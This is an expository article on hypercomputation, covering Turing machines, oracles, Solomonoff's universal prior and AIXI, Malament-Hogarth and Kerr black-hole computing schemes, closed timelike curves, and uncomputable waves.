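# Idealized Reasoning Agents in Worlds That Permit Hypercomputation

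## Turing machines, oracles and the universal prior

Hypercomputation means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. The Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory, but it cannot solve some precisely stated problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it ever stops. A few physical theories appear to permit devices that would solve it, but physicists, logicians and philosophers disagree about whether such a device could exist.

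Their dispute also bears on the theory of ideal prediction and action. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method for predicting any sequence of observations from its past, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that also chooses actions. Nobody can build either one because both need unlimited computing power, but researchers use them as a standard for the best that learning from data could achieve. Both assume that some program generates the observations, which may be false in a world with hypercomputation.

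### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. Each state has instructions with four parts: the symbol to look for, the symbol to replace it with, the direction to move, and the next state. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and the contents of the tape are its output. A *universal* Turing machine takes a description of any other machine, called a program, along with an input, and reproduces what that machine would do.

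There are only countably many programs, since each is a finite string, but there are uncountably many ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every whole number. Most such assignments therefore can't be computed by any program. Turing identified a 
specific function that can't be computed, the one that gives the answers to the halting problem. Suppose that some program H solved this problem, so that for any program and any input, H would stop and correctly output whether the program halts on that input. Then one could write a program D that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs that p halts, and stops if H outputs that p runs forever. When given its own text, D therefore halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such H exists.

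Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no general method can identify every program that never halts. Much of mathematics depends on whether particular programs run forever. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a device that solved the halting problem would settle the conjecture with one question.

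The proof does not rule out the box, because the contradiction arises only if D is a program of the same kind as those H examines. Ord and Kieu make this point in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* against several attempts to refute hypercomputation by logic alone. They argue that a type of machine leads to a contradiction only if it can compute its own diagonal function (the function that D computes), which the proposed hypercomputers cannot do.

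### Oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

An oracle is a black box that answers every question of a fixed kind, whether or not a Turing machine could. Turing described machines with oracles in 1939. Such a machine marks out a number on its tape, enters a special "call" state, and then moves to one of two states depending on the oracle's answer. With a halting oracle, it can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for machines that also have a halting oracle, because the proof above applies to them word for word. An oracle for that harder problem leaves a still harder one unsolved, and so on without end.

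The arithmetical hierarchy ranks these problems by the quantifiers needed to define them. "Program p halts" means that *there exists* a number of steps t after which p has stopped. "Program p runs forever" means that *for all* t, p has not stopped after t steps. A Turing machine can check either condition for any given t. Σ marks levels whose definitions begin with "there exists", Π marks levels whose definitions begin with "for all", and Δ marks the problems that belong to both.

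| Level | Form of the definition | Example | What decides every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | no unlimited search | Does p halt within a thousand steps? | a Turing machine |
| Σ₁ | there exists t | Does p ever halt? | a halting oracle |
| Π₁ | for all t | Does p run forever? | a halting oracle |
| Δ₂ | both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ form | Does p halt while q runs forever? | a halting oracle |
| Σ₂ | there exists n such that for all t | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? | an oracle for the next halting problem up |
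| Π₂ | for all n there exists t | Does p halt on every input? | an oracle for the next halting problem up |

A Turing machine cannot decide the Δ₂ example, but it can make guesses that eventually settle on the truth. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" if p stops while q is still running, and returns to "no" for good if q stops as well. The guess is permanently correct after at most two changes, although an observer cannot always tell whether the last change has happened. Quantities that can be approximated in this way are *limit computable*, and a Turing machine cannot even approximate quantities above this level. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares the procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which can be interrupted at any moment for a provisional answer.

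Some limit computable numbers are a little better behaved. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below, with estimates that only rise, yet without ever knowing how close they are. The standard example is Omega, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a program halts if one picks its bits by tossing a fair coin:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

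Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and the programming language must be one in which no program is the beginning of another. One can approximate Omega by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p stops. The total climbs towards Omega, but a long program that is still running may or may not stop later and add to it.

The first n binary digits of Omega would settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. One would run all programs, adding up the probabilities of those that halt, until the total reached the number given by those n digits. After that, no program of n bits or fewer could still halt, because it would push the total past Omega. The digits hold this information as densely as possible. Ord's 2002 survey, *Hypercomputation*, contrasts them with a plain list of halting answers, which can be compressed. The answers for a thousand programs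 can be recovered from the number that halt, which takes about ten bits to write down. One runs all thousand until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Omega's digits also pass every computable test of randomness. Ord adds that they are patternless only relative to Turing machines, since a short program with a halting oracle prints them all.

### Measures and semimeasures

Solomonoff's method applies to a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time, and richer observations can be coded as bits. A hypothesis about the sequence is a *measure* μ, which assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two continuations sum to its own, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A measure is *computable* if a program can calculate μ(x) to any desired precision for every x. For example, the measure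 for a fair coin is computable and assigns probability 2^(−t) to every string of length t. The measure that puts all the probability on the binary digits of π is also computable.

A *semimeasure* μ need only give the empty string probability at most 1 and satisfy μ(x0) + μ(x1) ≤ μ(x). The sum can be smaller than μ(x) when μ describes the output of a machine that reads random bits and writes from left to right without erasing. On some inputs the machine writes x and then nothing more, so the probability of those inputs counts toward μ(x) but not toward μ(x0) or μ(x1).

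Solomonoff's theory needs semimeasures because no program can list the computable measures and nothing else. That would require determining which programs produce output forever. But a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which correspond to the machines just described. It is less clear what the lost probability means. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explores interpreting it literally, as the chance that the sequence ends or, for an agent, the chance of death. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts such readings because one could encode the end of the world in the bits themselves, and regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity.

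### The universal prior and what it guarantees

The universal prior is the probability that a universal machine U of this left-to-right kind, with coin tosses for a program, produces output that starts with x. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the formula as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x (only minimal ones, so that no program counts again with idle bits at its end), and ℓ(p) is the length of p. Short programs dominate the sum, so strings with a short description have a high probability. The same prior can take the form of a weighted average over hypotheses:

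$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here ν ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. The predicted probability that the next bit is b, after the string x, is M(xb)/M(x). This is in effect Bayes's rule, since each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data.

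Since every term in the average is positive, M(x) is never smaller than any one of them. That is *dominance*: for each hypothesis ν in the class,

$$M(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

The constant does not depend on x. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives it as 2^(−ℓ(q)), where q is the code that makes U imitate the machine behind ν. If q is 300 bits long, the constant is 2^(−300). This is tiny, but it stays the same however much data comes in, while a hypothesis that keeps predicting worse than ν falls further and further behind, so if ν is true, it has only a finite disadvantage to overcome.

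The main theorem, which Solomonoff proved in 1978, turns this into a guarantee. Let the data come from any computable measure μ, and write x<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the bits before time t. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the bound as follows, with the expectation E taken under μ:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$$

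The left side sums, over all time, the squared difference between the predictor's probability of a 0 and the true probability. The proof bounds each squared difference by half the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far apart the two predictions are. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* shows in detail that the relative entropies of the single steps add up to the expected logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) for the whole string. Dominance caps that ratio at 1/w<sub>μ</sub>, whose logarithm is K(μ) ln 2.

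Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink to zero with probability one. Suppose the true law takes 1,000 bits to write down. Leaving the constant term aside, the total squared difference is at most about 347, and the predictor can expect to be off by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times in the whole future. This is very good for a predictor that starts with no knowledge of the law. But the bound depends on the choice of U, through both K and the O(1) term. Two universal machines yield priors within a constant factor of each other, but Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, a suitable choice of machine can give that factor any value.

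The universal prior M is lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate its values from below. Its predictions are ratios of two of these values, and an estimate of a ratio can rise or fall as the approximations improve, so the predictions are only limit computable. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument rules out any computable predictor with the same guarantee as M.

### AIXI

A predictor watches, whereas an agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees. AIXI exchanges signals with an environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a<sub>k</sub> and receives an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a reward r<sub>k</sub>, which is a number, for instance +1 for winning a game of chess and 0 at most other times. Hutter writes the rule for its choice in one line:

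$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to follow from the right. The last sum is the universal prior again, with actions added. It includes every program q that, given the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>, would return exactly these observations and rewards, and weights each by its length. All of AIXI's learning happens in this sum, because programs that contradict what it has already seen drop out. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the last cycle, m. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given what will be known by then. They alternate because the agent can see the result of one action before choosing the next. The "arg max" selects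 the first action of the best such plan.

Later versions of AIXI replace the fixed end m with an infinite future in which distant rewards count for less. They average over all lower semicomputable environments, including random ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because this class is so broad. AIXI is uncomputable, and in its exact form it is not even limit computable.

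Hutter concedes that the convergence results for AIXI are much weaker than those for passive prediction. AIXI is optimal by definition in one sense, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, because it attains the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence. This measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It excludes uncomputable environments, so AIXI's perfect score is no evidence of how well it would perform in one.

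### Two Church-Turing theses

Whether uncomputable environments could exist is a question about physics. The thesis that Turing and Alonzo Church proposed in 1936 does not settle it, although people often claim it does, because the thesis is about *effective calculation*. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) lists four conditions for a method to be effective: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result after finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, and it requires no ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis holds that Turing machines compute exactly the functions that have such a method. It cannot be proved, because "effective" is an informal notion, but few people doubt it, since the rival definitions of the 1930s all picked out the same functions.

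The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that no physical process computes more than a Turing machine can. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) words it the same way as the original Church-Turing thesis, except that "physically calculable" replaces "effectively calculable". The original thesis could be true and the physical one false if a machine did something that no clerk with a pencil could imitate. People disagree about which of the two should be called the Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher Jack Copeland holds that the original thesis was only about human calculation. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) treats this as a reinterpretation meant to save the thesis in case machines can hypercompute. The name matters little for physics. It is more useful to note, as *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory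 and Quantum Gravity* (2026) does, that every physical theory has its own version of the physical thesis, so hypercomputation may be possible under one theory but not another.

An *accelerated* Turing machine, a simple imaginary device, shows what a violation could look like. It takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter of a second for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. If it simulates a program and writes a 1 on a reserved square if the program ever halts, then after two seconds the square holds the answer to the halting problem for that program. The device is mathematically sound, and the difficulty is finding physics that would let it run.

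Martin Davis, who helped prove that no Turing machine can solve Hilbert's tenth problem, doubted that the search for hypercomputation would succeed. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) argued that Turing's model extends directly to any device that obeys the known laws of physics, so only an "astounding" development in physics could overturn the consensus, and the burden of proof lies with those who expect one. Ord saw no more reason to doubt that hypercomputation is possible than people had to doubt that space is curved before general relativity. Davis accepted that the universe might be hypercomputational, and gave a certain kind of black hole as an example of an astounding development.

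### Three ways the world could be

Ord sorts the possibilities by what anyone could do with them.

The first is that nature contains no hypercomputation at all, and a Turing machine could simulate every process in it.

In the second, some processes do what no Turing machine can, but nobody can harness them. Ord imagines a mineral rod whose exact length is an uncomputable number about which nothing else is known. Measuring it to ever more digits would produce an uncomputable sequence of no use to anyone. A fair coin is a simpler example. If tossed forever, it yields, with probability one, a sequence that no program prints, because programs can print only countably many infinite sequences.

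The third possibility is that people can harness hypercomputation, and Ord distinguishes two grades of this. If all rods of the mineral had the same uncomputable length, people could use one rod to predict the lengths of the others, but not to solve mathematical problems. If scientists also established that the length encoded the digits of Omega, for example, people could use the rod as a halting oracle.

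The convergence theorem for a universal predictor requires only that the environment's probabilities be computable, a condition that does not match Ord's boundaries. The coin belongs to his second possibility, but it causes the predictor no trouble because the *law* of the coin, one half for each outcome, is a computable measure and is therefore included in the average. Trouble can arise when the probabilities are not computable, or when the environment contains something like the Omega rod, whose digits are all fixed but which no program can reproduce.

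Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically "only function well if the true environment is in their hypothesis class", and they consider this assumption rather weak because the class is so large. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with it, because treating the class as truly universal means accepting something like the physical Church-Turing thesis, a commitment he finds hard to evaluate. The guarantees for these agents hold only for worlds inside the class, which leaves open how the agents would fare in a world outside it.

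## What general relativity allows: black holes and closed timelike curves

General relativity can produce the effect of an accelerated Turing machine without speeding up any machine. Clocks deep in a gravitational field run slower than clocks higher up, and the theory sets no upper limit on the difference. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can run forever and its entire run can lie in a traveller's past after a finite time on her watch.

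István Németi taught this idea in a course at Iowa State University in 1987, and David Malament described a similar one privately to the philosopher John Earman in 1988. Mark Hogarth applied it to the theory of computation in 1992. Wüthrich (2014) tells this history in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation* and examines what the traveller could learn.

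### An endless computation in the past of one event

A *worldline* is the path of an object through space and time. Its length is its *proper time* τ, the time that a clock carried along it would show. The *causal past* of an event p, written J⁻(p), contains every event from which something no faster than light could reach p. A *Malament-Hogarth spacetime* is one that contains a worldline γ and an event p such that

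$$\int_\gamma d\tau = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \subset J^-(p)$$

Another worldline then leads from near the start of γ to the meeting event p in a finite time. The computer follows γ, and the traveller follows this shorter worldline. Signals from the computer can reach her at p, though the computer itself cannot.

The simplest example is an artificial spacetime, made by removing one point r from the flat spacetime of special relativity and stretching times and distances without limit near the gap. A worldline that heads for r now goes on forever, yet the whole worldline lies in the past of an event a little later than r.

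Stannett (2015), in *Towards Formal Verification of Computations and Hypercomputations in Relativistic Physics*, reduces the procedure to two short programs on two ordinary Turing machines. For the halting problem they work as follows:

1. The machines start side by side with a copy of the program P. The traveller's machine stores the answer "runs forever" and leaves for p.
2. The other machine stays on γ and simulates P step by step. If P halts, it sends one message to p that changes the stored answer to "halts". Otherwise it never sends anything.
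3. At p the traveller's machine waits one second, in case a message arrives at the last moment, and then reports the stored answer.

Suppose that P halts after ten trillion steps. The computer gets that far because it has infinite time along γ, and its message reaches p because every point of γ lies in the past of p. If P never halts, the computer sends no message. Normally, the absence of a message doesn't show that a program will run forever, because the program might still halt later. At p it does, because the computer's entire run lies in the past of p and any message would already have arrived.

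The extra computational power comes entirely from where the two machines are in spacetime. Neither is an accelerated Turing machine, because neither takes infinitely many steps in a finite time by its own clock.

### A computer in orbit around a rotating black hole

Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, moved the scheme to a kind of object that astronomers have good reason to believe in. The Kerr solution of Einstein's equations describes a rotating black hole with mass m and angular momentum a per unit of mass, in units that make the speed of light and the gravitational constant equal to 1. If a is not zero but smaller than m, the hole has two horizons, at the radii

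$$r_\pm = m \pm \sqrt{m^2 - a^2}$$

With a = 0.6m, for example, the outer and inner horizons lie at 1.8m and 0.2m. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can return. The singularity, inside the inner horizon, is a ring that a traveller can miss.

The computer circles the hole forever on a stable orbit above its equator. The traveller starts from the same place and falls in. Etesi and Németi show that if her energy is E and her angular momentum lies between 2mEr₋/a and 2mEr₊/a, she reaches the inner horizon after a finite time, at an event that has the computer's whole future in its past. Both move in free fall, whereas an earlier proposal by Itamar Pitowsky required the traveller to accelerate without limit.

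A non-rotating black hole would need electric charge to serve the same purpose. Without rotation or charge, the black hole has no inner horizon, the traveller cannot avoid the singularity, and light that the computer sends too late does not reach her before she hits it.

The traveller cannot send the answer back out, because no signal from inside can escape through the outer horizon. If a message arrives, she knows that P will halt, so she can run it herself to obtain its output.

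Etesi and Németi argue that an idealized device could decide uncomputable questions if classical general relativity were the whole of physics. They do not claim that any device could do so under all of known physics. Such an argument shows what a theory's equations permit, but it cannot show that real black holes have the interior that the Kerr solution describes. That depends on disturbances and quantum effects that the exact solution leaves out.

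### How much such spacetimes could decide

With a single message, the Kerr design decides any question of the form "there exists" or "for all" (the levels Σ₁ and Π₁ of the arithmetical hierarchy). Welch, in *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes*, showed that more messages extend this to every Δ₂ question, provided their number is always finite but not limited in advance. The computer runs a limit computable procedure and sends a message whenever its guess changes, and at the inner horizon the traveller takes the last message as the answer. A fixed limit on messages would exclude part of Δ₂, because for some of these questions no program can calculate how many times to expect the guess to change.

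Hogarth reached higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy by nesting Malament-Hogarth regions. To decide the Π₂ question of whether P halts on every input, his construction uses an infinite sequence of these regions, each in the past of the next and all in the past of one final event. The first region is used to decide whether P halts on input 0. If it does, a signal starts the computation in the next region, which tests input 1, and so on. If P runs forever on some input, the region testing that input sends a message to the final event instead. If no message arrives there, P halts on every input. A sequence of such sequences decides questions at the next level, and a spacetime with regions nested to every finite depth decides every question of arithmetic.

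Welch showed that the nesting can continue past all the finite levels. Every *hyperarithmetic* question can be decided in some Malament-Hogarth spacetime. These are roughly the questions reached by extending the arithmetical hierarchy through infinite levels in a way that a program can describe. But each spacetime has an upper limit on the levels it can reach. Under standard assumptions, a spacetime contains a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every other point, so any open region includes at least one of them. Since the regions for different levels do not overlap, there can be only countably many regions, but the full hierarchy of such questions (the Borel hierarchy) has uncountably many levels.

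These results are about what is mathematically possible. Hogarth obtains the nested regions by cutting points out of flat spacetime, and no known form of matter would produce the stretching around them. Welch concedes that finite beings could not set up the infinitely many machines in a finite time, and he doubts that our universe contains even one Malament-Hogarth region. The Kerr design is a more serious candidate because it needs only one computer and a solution of Einstein's equations that astronomers already use.

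### Blueshift, faint signals and unlimited resources

Earman objected that the traveller would burn. In her last moments before the inner horizon, she receives light from an infinite stretch of outside time, so the light reaches her with ever higher frequency and energy. A computer that transmitted continuously would deliver infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends at most one short message, which keeps the energy finite. Wüthrich points out that starlight also reaches her, and that she survives only if it fades fast enough. Etesi and Németi cite calculations by Burko and Ori in which the effects of the radiation stay finite, but they accept that the matter needs more study.

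It is harder to see how she could recognize the message. The later the computer sends it, the shorter it is when it arrives, and the closer to the horizon she is by then. A formula that Luk and Sbierski (2026) give in *The formation of a weak null singularity* implies that the crowding is exponential. A message sent at time t reaches the traveller when she has roughly this much time left:

$$m\,e^{-\kappa t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{2(r_-^2 + a^2)}$$

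For a black hole of ten million solar masses with a = 0.6m, the time left before the horizon shrinks by a factor of e about every 25 seconds. A message sent after 45 minutes would arrive with less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds left. That is about the Planck time, below which physicists doubt that time intervals have any meaning.

Etesi and Németi suggest that the traveller could keep retuning her clock to measure ever shorter intervals. They rely on an estimate by Ng, in which a clock that runs for a time ΔT has an error of at least (ΔT·t<sub>P</sub>²)^(1/3), where t<sub>P</sub> is the Planck time. But for intervals shorter than t<sub>P</sub>, this error is larger than the interval. They concede that the scheme might fail if there is a smallest unit of time. The traveller would then learn only whether P halts within the first hour or so, which she could also learn without making the trip.

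Németi and Gyula Dávid proposed ways around the blueshift problem, and Wüthrich reviews them. The computer could fly away from the black hole so fast that the redshift from its motion cancels the blueshift, but this may take unlimited energy. A messenger could follow the traveller into the hole and signal to her from beyond the inner horizon, but only if spacetime continues there. The computer could also drop matter into the black hole and change the pattern if P halts, but it would need supplies forever. Wüthrich also considers sending the signal with entangled particles, but finds no working protocol.

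Wüthrich considers interpreting the computer's silence the most serious difficulty apart from the signalling. The traveller can conclude from silence that the computer runs forever only once she has passed the meeting event, and nothing at the horizon marks that event. Regular messages that the computer is still running would help her locate it, but they would bring back the infinite blueshift.

The computer also needs unlimited memory and energy, and it must never break down. Wüthrich accepts these assumptions because they are consistent with the known laws of physics. They are also mild for this subject, since every Turing machine has an endless tape. A more specific problem is that quantum theory predicts that black holes slowly evaporate, after which the computer would have nowhere to send a message. Feeding the hole could postpone this, but only if the expansion of the universe slows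 enough for the supplies to last.

### Determinism and cosmic censorship

A *globally hyperbolic* spacetime has a *Cauchy surface*, a slice that every worldline without endpoints crosses exactly once. The state of the world on that slice fixes everything before and after it. No Malament-Hogarth spacetime has a Cauchy surface. If one did, it would have one through the meeting event p. No other event on that surface could send a signal to p, but every event on the computer's worldline can. The computer would therefore run forever without reaching the surface, which contradicts the definition of a Cauchy surface.

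Etesi shows in *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* that p must lie on or beyond a *Cauchy horizon*, the boundary of the region that the initial state determines. In the Kerr solution this is the inner horizon. Earman worried that the traveller could not distinguish the computer's message from stray radiation out of a singularity. Etesi and Németi answer that she can use the arrival time to estimate when P is supposed to have halted, rerun P that far, and discard the message if P has not halted.

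The loss of determinism may be a sign that the solution is unrealistic. Roger Penrose's conjecture of *strong cosmic censorship* says that this loss occurs only in exceptional cases, and that a spacetime which develops from generic initial conditions cannot continue past the region they determine. The expected reason is again the blueshift, which would amplify even the slightest disturbance from outside until the inner horizon became singular. Etesi (2012), in *A proof of the Geroch–Horowitz–Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture*, suggests that censorship and the physical Church-Turing thesis are roughly equivalent, if the thesis covers only *stable* devices. The argument for equivalence depends on a further conjecture that nobody has proved, but the step from censorship to the thesis, which is the one that matters here, does not. If generic spacetimes are globally hyperbolic,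 they contain no meeting events.

Whether Penrose was right depends on how smooth a continuation has to be. Dafermos and Luk disproved the strongest version of the conjecture in a proof published in 2025. They showed that in a slightly disturbed Kerr black hole the metric, which gives all times and distances, still extends continuously across part of the Cauchy horizon. In April 2026 Luk and Sbierski proved that a *weak null singularity* forms there, which means that the metric has a continuous extension but no Lipschitz extension, in which it would change at a bounded rate. Their theorem assumes that the disturbance dies away neither too fast nor too slowly, as physicists expect of generic disturbances. Gurriaran (2026) proved a similar result under a related assumption in *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near $i_+$*.

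In the Kerr design, the traveller might well reach the singularity intact. Etesi and Németi quote an estimate by Ori that a black hole of ten million solar masses, a million years after a disturbance, would stretch her by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. Any message that P has halted would also reach her before the horizon, where spacetime is still regular. But until she reaches the horizon, only a finite part of the computer's run lies in her past, so she is no better off than someone who waits beside the computer. She can conclude that P runs forever only at the horizon itself. The meeting event there is part of spacetime if the metric need only be continuous, but if the metric must be Lipschitz, spacetime ends before that event and the traveller cannot hypercompute.

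Quantum effects make the problem worse. In semiclassical calculations, which place quantum fields in a classical spacetime, the energy of the fields grows without limit at the inner horizon. *Exploring quantum fields in rotating black holes* (2025) reports that, for a rotating black hole in an expanding universe, the leading part of this divergence does not depend on the state of the fields, so choosing the state carefully would not prevent it.

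The effect of this energy on the black hole is less certain. According to *Semiclassical evolution of a dynamically formed spherical black hole* (2025), earlier studies found that the energy would probably produce a strong singularity if a Cauchy horizon were about to form. Another conjecture is that the inner horizon would move rapidly outward until the trapped region disappeared, long before the black hole could evaporate. *Testing the Kerr hypothesis with orbital frequencies* (2026) describes the final outcome as unsettled because calculations based on the Kerr solution become unreliable once the interior has changed substantially.

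Inner-extremal horizons, for which the blueshift rate κ is zero, may escape both the classical and the quantum instability. *Semiclassical regularity of compact trapped regions* (2026) finds that the growth does not occur there. But that result concerns black holes without a Cauchy horizon, and a meeting event requires one, so a black hole could be stable in this way and still be useless for hypercomputation. On present evidence, real black holes probably differ from the Kerr solution at the inner horizon, where the design depends on it.

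### Computers with closed timelike curves

Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain *closed timelike curves*, worldlines that return to their starting point in space and time. Nobody knows whether they can exist, and creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) works out what a Turing machine could compute with one.

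It is tempting to think that the machine could compute for as long as it likes and send the answer back to the start. But whatever goes around the loop must be consistent with itself. Suppose that the loop carries one bit and that the computer flips it on each pass. If the bit is 0, it must be 1, and the other way round. In 1991 David Deutsch resolved such paradoxes by allowing probabilities. If the bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, flipping it changes nothing. In general, if S is what the computer does to the contents of the loop, those contents must follow a probability distribution D that S leaves unchanged:

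$$S(D) = D$$

Such a distribution is a *fixed point*. One always exists if the loop has finitely many possible contents, but may not if it has infinitely many. For example, an operation that adds 1 to a whole number has no fixed point, because every pass raises the smallest number that has positive probability. Aaronson and colleagues therefore allow only computations that have a fixed point.

To find out whether P halts, let the loop carry a string, which the computer treats as a record of the first t steps of P. It follows three rules:

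- If the record is correct and shows P halting, send it back unchanged.
- If the record is correct but P is still running, toss a coin. On heads, send back the record with one more step added. On tails, send back the record of zero steps.
- If the string is not a correct record, send back the record of zero steps.

If P halts, every other string eventually leads to the record of P halting, which then never changes, so the only fixed point gives that record probability 1. If P runs forever, the only fixed point gives the record of zero steps probability 1/2, the record of one step 1/4, the record of two steps 1/8, and so on. The computer can therefore tell whether P halts by reading the loop once. When P runs forever, the record that the computer finds covers only one step on average, but even a record that short proves that P never halts, because if P halted, the loop would contain only the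 record of its halting.

Aaronson and colleagues also showed that computers with such loops, whether classical or quantum, can decide exactly the questions that a computer with a halting oracle can decide, which is the level Δ₂. To show that a halting oracle is enough, they go through all finite approximations to possible fixed points and use the oracle to check whether repeated passes around the loop would ever carry each one far away. An approximation that never strays far must lie close to a true fixed point, so the answer can be read from it with only a small error.

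The Kerr traveller also reaches Δ₂ with an unlimited but finite number of messages. This level is high enough to run Solomonoff's predictor, but not exact AIXI. However, a world with such a loop could also contain a device that prints the answers to the halting problem one after another. Solomonoff's guarantee does not cover that sequence, so the physics that would let someone build the predictor would also put the world outside the class for which the predictor is ideal.

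The result requires a loop that can carry strings of any length. With a loop that carries only a fixed number of bits, a computer could decide only what an ordinary computer can, though perhaps much faster. Aaronson and colleagues answer doubts that an unlimited loop could be built by pointing out that an ordinary Turing machine must also accept inputs of any length. Stannett considers a computer that itself travels around the loop. Because it must return to its initial state after each circuit, it can execute only a limited number of steps and is less powerful than it would be without the loop.

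The computing power of a closed timelike curve also depends on the rule for consistency. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a rule based on *postselection*, which counts only the runs that return the loop to its initial state. If every run must halt, this rule adds nothing to what a Turing machine can compute. If runs may go on forever, a machine can decide whether a program P halts. With probability 1%, it stops at once and outputs "no". Otherwise it simulates P and outputs "yes" if P halts. If P halts, 99% of the runs output "yes". If P runs forever, only the "no" runs remain, because runs that never end do not count.

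Deutsch doubted that such loops would perform hard computations. The consistency condition applies to the full physical state in the loop, including the hardware, and not only to the string the computer is supposed to process. The loop might therefore settle into a fixed point in which the circuit boards have melted and the computer computes nothing. Engineers can make hardware failures very rare in ordinary spacetime, but they may not be able to do so in a world with closed timelike curves. Aaronson and colleagues leave open which physical laws would always allow a fixed point of this kind. Two sets of laws could support exactly the same computers in ordinary spacetime, yet only one might allow a time loop to solve the halting problem.

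## Analog and quantum devices

The relativistic designs get their computing power from the shape of spacetime. Most of the proposals that would fit in a laboratory rely instead on real numbers, which have infinitely many digits and which physicists use to describe positions, charges and fields. Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, notes that if the initial state of a system is drawn at random from a continuum, with probability one no program can generate that state. The difficulty is getting a useful uncomputable number into an apparatus and reading it out.

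### A wave that starts computable

The wave equation describes how sound and light spread. In *The wave equation with computable initial data*, Richards and Pour-El (1981) found a wave in three dimensions that starts from a computable shape but whose height later becomes uncomputable. A shape is computable here if a program can calculate its height at any given point to any desired precision.

A simple construction of the same kind shows how this can happen. Number all programs, run them in parallel, and let a(n) be the number of the nth program to halt. Give the wave the same height at all points at distance r from a centre, and near r = 1 let that height be

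$$f(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-a(n)}\, 2^{-n} \sin\big(2^n (r-1)\big)$$

Each program that halts adds a ripple. The nth ripple is lower than 2^(−n), so waiting for 34 programs to halt is enough to know the height to ten decimal places. At r = 1 the nth ripple has slope 2^(−a(n)), where a(n) is the number of the nth program to halt, so the slope depends on the program's number and not on when it halts. A program with a low number that halts very late adds a ripple that is too small to notice but quite steep. The total slope at r = 1 is the sum of 2^(−a(n)), and the kth binary digit of this sum is 1 if and only if program k halts.

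If the wave starts at rest, the ripples travel inwards and meet at the centre, where the height at time 1 is

$$u(0,1) = f(1) + f'(1)$$

Since f(1) = 0, the height at the centre now equals the uncomputable slope. *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data* (Pour-El and Zhong, 1997) strengthened the result with a wave that is uncomputable near every point of a region of space and time.

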